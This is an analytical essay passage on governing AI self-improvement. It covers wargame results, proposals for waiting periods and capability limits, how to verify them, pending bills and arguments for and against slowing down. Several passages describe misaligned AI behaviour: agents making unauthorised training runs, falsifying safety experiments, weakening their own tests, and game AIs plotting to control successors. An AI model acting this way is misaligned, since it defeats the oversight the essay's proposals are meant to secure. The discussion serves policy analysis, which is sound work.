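In a tabletop exercise, players make the decisions that a scenario's writers would otherwise make. In Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019, they act as government leaders and company executives. The people who run it have reported on 43 games, played over four years and totaling almost 200 hours. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes their finding that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". The firms in the games stressed safety to governments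 but often gave it low priority internally. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed the players but didn't stop them, and made relations between them less stable.

"Generally" isn't a count, so these games don't show how often players race. The organisers also wrote the rules that decide how much a lead is worth, and players who cause a disaster face no consequences outside the game. The finding about safety is a little more informative than the one about racing, because nothing obvious in the set-up forces players to tell governments one thing and do another.

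The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise, which can take more than six hours. Players take roles such as the American government, China, the leading companies and the AI systems. According to a teaching walkthrough of *AI 2027*, roughly 25 such exercises informed the scenario, so games that resemble it are not independent support for it.

Players' accounts of individual games suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which government is worried. In one game, the American government was more alarmed about AI, and more competent, than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the alarmed and competent government, and the AI systems won easily because China had much less power to make others stop. Both results fit the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the country with most of the compute is able to wait.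 But these are only two games, and the government's alarm was written into a role in each, so they can't show how a real government would behave.

In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a Chinese crash programme in AI, participants had to judge whether technical claims were true. The programme's timetable implied some of these claims, and an American company asking for government support made others. OpenBrain's committee has an easier task, since everyone in the story agrees that DeepCent is two months behind. A real committee might get its estimate of the rival's position from the company that wants permission to continue.

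In one group's game of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the AI systems were all misaligned, and they refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't expect to be able to control the more capable systems it would produce. Most models of the chain leave out this possibility, though Chalmers had listed disinclination among the things that could stop a chain. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 faces the same problem of controlling its successor, Agent-5, and solves it in about a month.

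## Proposals to limit the pace and keep people deciding

OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* has to decide whether to freeze a model it distrusts while a rival is two months behind. Several proposals would settle part of that decision in advance, ideally with a rule that also binds the rival. They apply to different parts of the loop in which AI systems design their successors, and most are clearer about what companies should do than about how anyone would check that they did it.

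### A red line on self-improvement

In 2024, an international group of scientists called for a ban on AI systems improving themselves or one another unless people explicitly approve and help. The proposal covers the whole self-improvement loop, but it doesn't define approval or specify how much people must contribute. A manager might comply by reading an AI-written summary before launching a training run, and a team might comply by giving its AI agents a short list of research directions and letting them do the rest.

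After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to make the idea more precise in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They set out what people would need to know and control, though they didn't define approval either. By the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems. They should also be able to detect agents misusing compute, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. They shouldn't rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI.

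Two more recommendations apply by the time AI could reach catastrophic abilities quickly (for example, within a year) with little compute or human help. Companies should promptly tell their governments about catastrophic risks they discover, and protect their critical software from theft by people or AI systems.

A company reaches the threshold for the first pair of recommendations when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers would. If output is proportional to staff, that happens once AI more than doubles what each person produces. Redwood's guess of a 1.55-fold uplift for the spring of 2026 was below the threshold, and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported was well above it. METR found that Anthropic's overall progress had about doubled by the autumn, mostly because of AI, so the company has probably crossed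 the threshold.

However, Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and their recommendations are not binding. A company that ignored them would gain time on its rivals, and outsiders might not find out.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

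A 90-day wait allows at most about four successive generations a year. The real number would be lower because building each model also takes time.

| Wait | Most generations a year if building takes no time | If building each model takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 8 |
| 60 days | 6 | 4 |
| 90 days | 4 | 3 |

A company could still put new models to work more often than every 90 days by having several waiting at once. For example, it might finish a model every month and let each one wait 90 days. But the models helping to build the latest one would all be at least 90 days old, so a line of descent could have at most about four generations a year. In Ord's theorem, this fixed generation time rules out singular growth.

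The wait delays the point at which a better model can speed up research, but it doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last. While the new model waits, its predecessor keeps doing research, and the results can go into the next model. The median starting speed in Davidson and Houlden's simulation is eight times the recent pace of software progress. At that speed, 90 days of research yields about two years' worth of progress, and four such periods yield about eight years' worth in one year, even if the pace never rises.

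This is why the estimated effects are modest. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) add the wait to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

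Gould and Bostock contrast these delays with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Still, a few months could be useful if people used the time well. Unlike an approval requirement, a wait ends on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has understood the model. Amodei's plan would address this by letting the government block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

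Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short. If six more generations separate today's models from extremely dangerous ones, six waits add up to only 84 days. The real delay would be shorter if research continued during each wait.

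Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. So the length of a postponement is a poor guide to how much it slows the chain of successor systems.

Competition can undermine a voluntary wait because rivals can skip it. A legally required wait, like a stock-market circuit breaker, would hold back every company under the same law, but not companies abroad.

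### How to check that a company is waiting

To check that a company has waited before using a new model, an outsider has to know when the model was finished and whether anyone has used it since. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the waiting period start when the company files a hash of the model with an auditor. The hash is a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. The auditor doesn't need to see the weights, but the company can't later swap in a different model without changing the code. For 10 to 90 days after filing, the company could use that version only for safety testing.

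The proposal lets the company keep training the model during the wait. If training had to stop, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would pile up for use as soon as training resumed. The proposal also compares each version with the last model that completed its wait, so a company can't avoid waiting by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" better than the one before.

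A hash can prove which model the company filed and when, but it can't prove that nobody used the model early or that the company filed every model it had. Checking those things requires someone to see what is running on the company's computers. Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators monitor figures such as how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its compute. But evaluators can reassure rivals only if they can publish enough of what they find, and Anthropic's redactions show that they may not be able to publish much.

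### A limit on capability

OpenAI's proposal is closer to limiting the size of each step. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on capability limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. A faster chain of successors would reach each limit sooner and then have to stop.

Pachocki's main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its private test code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematics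 problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Evidently, a small drop in either measure can accompany a large gain in ability.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on this one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. If that index is scaled like Epoch AI's, where the best score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, the 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

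A limit on loss could even stop the wrong model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives the example of GPT-4.5, which the limit would have blocked before o3 because its loss was lower, even though it scored only 137.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, and so would seem weaker than it was.

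Kaplan's most serious objection to limiting pretraining is that companies would do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. The limit would also still allow further training of an existing model, which is one of the quickest ways for an AI system to produce a successor.

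Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Each company measures it on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI may correspond to a different number at Anthropic. An auditor could give every company the same secret test, but The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be useful as part of a larger set of rules, which seems right because companies could easily get round that limit if it were the only rule.

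### Bills that would make limits binding

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A California state senator introduced another, SB 27, a few days later, but none of the four is law.

| Bill | Main limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | A regulator could limit growth in capabilities or inputs and require human oversight | Government evaluators inside companies |
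| MONITOR Act (federal) | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| SB 27 (California) | A cap on the share of compute used for AI research, and a wait before new models help with it | Companies' own reports at first, with independent checks from October 2028 |

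A model may have started work on its successor before regulators approve it for release. The SAFE AI Act would have the government test models before internal use as well. The Act would also let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight", which according to Hashim and colleagues would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research, although someone would still have to define "meaningful".

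Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, though the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Eighteen months is enough for six generations of AI systems even with a 90-day wait for each, and for more without the wait.

SB 27 would take effect sooner, in April 2027. Its wait would limit the number of steps, and its cap on compute would limit their size by leaving less for experiments, training runs and research agents. The cap should slow progress more as research becomes more automated. Under Redwood's formula, halving the compute for experiments slows software progress by about 27%. But if AI agents do all the work, halving the compute for both experiments and agents halves the pace.

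Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but their *Analyzing SB 27* identifies serious gaps in it. The draft doesn't yet specify the length of the wait or the level of the cap. It also exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, a model trained just under that threshold a year from now could match one that takes six times as much compute to train today. A company could use these small models for research while waiting to use its large ones. It could also benefit from research by start-ups, which could use its newest models without waiting.

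### What a credible pause would need

A full pause would apply to the whole loop at once. Anthropic says a meaningful slowdown or pause would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

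Verification is the hardest of these conditions to meet. A missile silo is large and has one purpose, but the chips used to answer customers' questions can also be used to train a model. The temptation to cheat is strong because whoever secretly continues while the others pause could end up in the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, including the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic notes that the necessary institutions and trust took decades to build.

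A frontier training run ties up a large computing cluster for months, so inspectors who knew where the chips were would have a reasonable chance of noticing it. Small experiments and improvements to the software around a model need far less hardware, so they are harder to detect. During a pause, a company could stop its large runs, truthfully report that it had done so, and still develop much better algorithms. The same could happen under a rule that limits only large runs.

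Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. This plan relies more on a short pause as a signal than on being able to verify a long one from the start.

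### The case against slowing down

Companies may shape rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the terms, because his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Regulatory capture can produce rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or rules too weak to constrain them. SB 27 largely avoids the first problem by applying its main limits only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research.

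There is some evidence of the second problem. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October that was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The proposal in Amodei's November essay is stronger in at least one respect, because it would leave states free to go further in most areas and wouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both positions. Self-interest is a good reason to have someone else write the final rules, but it doesn't show that a waiting period is a bad idea.

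Governments could also abuse these powers. An agency that can block a training run could delay a company its leaders dislike, or demand favours for approval. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own risks. Fixed rules, such as a set waiting period, leave officials less room for abuse than case-by-case approval, but they don't let officials act on what evaluators learn about a particular model.

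Delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by four months would result in about two million more deaths.

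Two million is about 0.025% of the people now alive. If we count only the lives of people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.025 percentage points. That is a small reduction for anyone who takes such a catastrophe seriously, but a delay that did nothing for safety wouldn't achieve it. The delay may also cause fewer than two million deaths, since trials of new drugs take years however quickly AI designs them.

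Finally, a slowdown could help whoever ignores it. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones. If Lifland's estimate is right and Chinese companies didn't slow down too, an American wait of 60 to 90 days could use up half or more of that lead. Amodei answers that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as tighter chip controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This is plausible for a delay of a few months, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which no American lead could cover without an agreement with China.

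### Whether automated safety research could keep pace

If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, there may be less need to slow down. The best evidence is the weak-to-strong experiment, in which agents did far better in five days than two researchers did in seven. A 90-day wait would fit 18 five-day projects in sequence, or many more in parallel. Anthropic's 14-day rule bars a new model from research meant to make future models more capable, so the model could presumably spend the wait on safety research.

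But that experiment had an automatic score, and the method that Anthropic tried on a production model brought no clear gain. Much safety research has no such score because it is about whether a model would behave well in situations nobody has tested, so people have to judge the results. If judging takes a fifth of the original research time, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to fivefold, however fast the agents are. Computers can quickly check more of the results in capabilities research, so it could advance faster than safety research even if agents were equally good at both.

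Having a new model do safety research during its own wait is also risky. Clymer and colleagues warn that misaligned agents could falsify the results of safety experiments or put bugs in the code. A misaligned new model could use the 90 days to weaken the tests it was about to face. An older, better-understood model would be safer, though probably less capable.

Safety research also can't keep pace if companies don't give it enough compute. SB 27 would let a California agency set a minimum for this compute from July 2027. Anthropic now proposes that evaluators check how a company divides its compute, although it dropped a planned check of this during METR's assessment.
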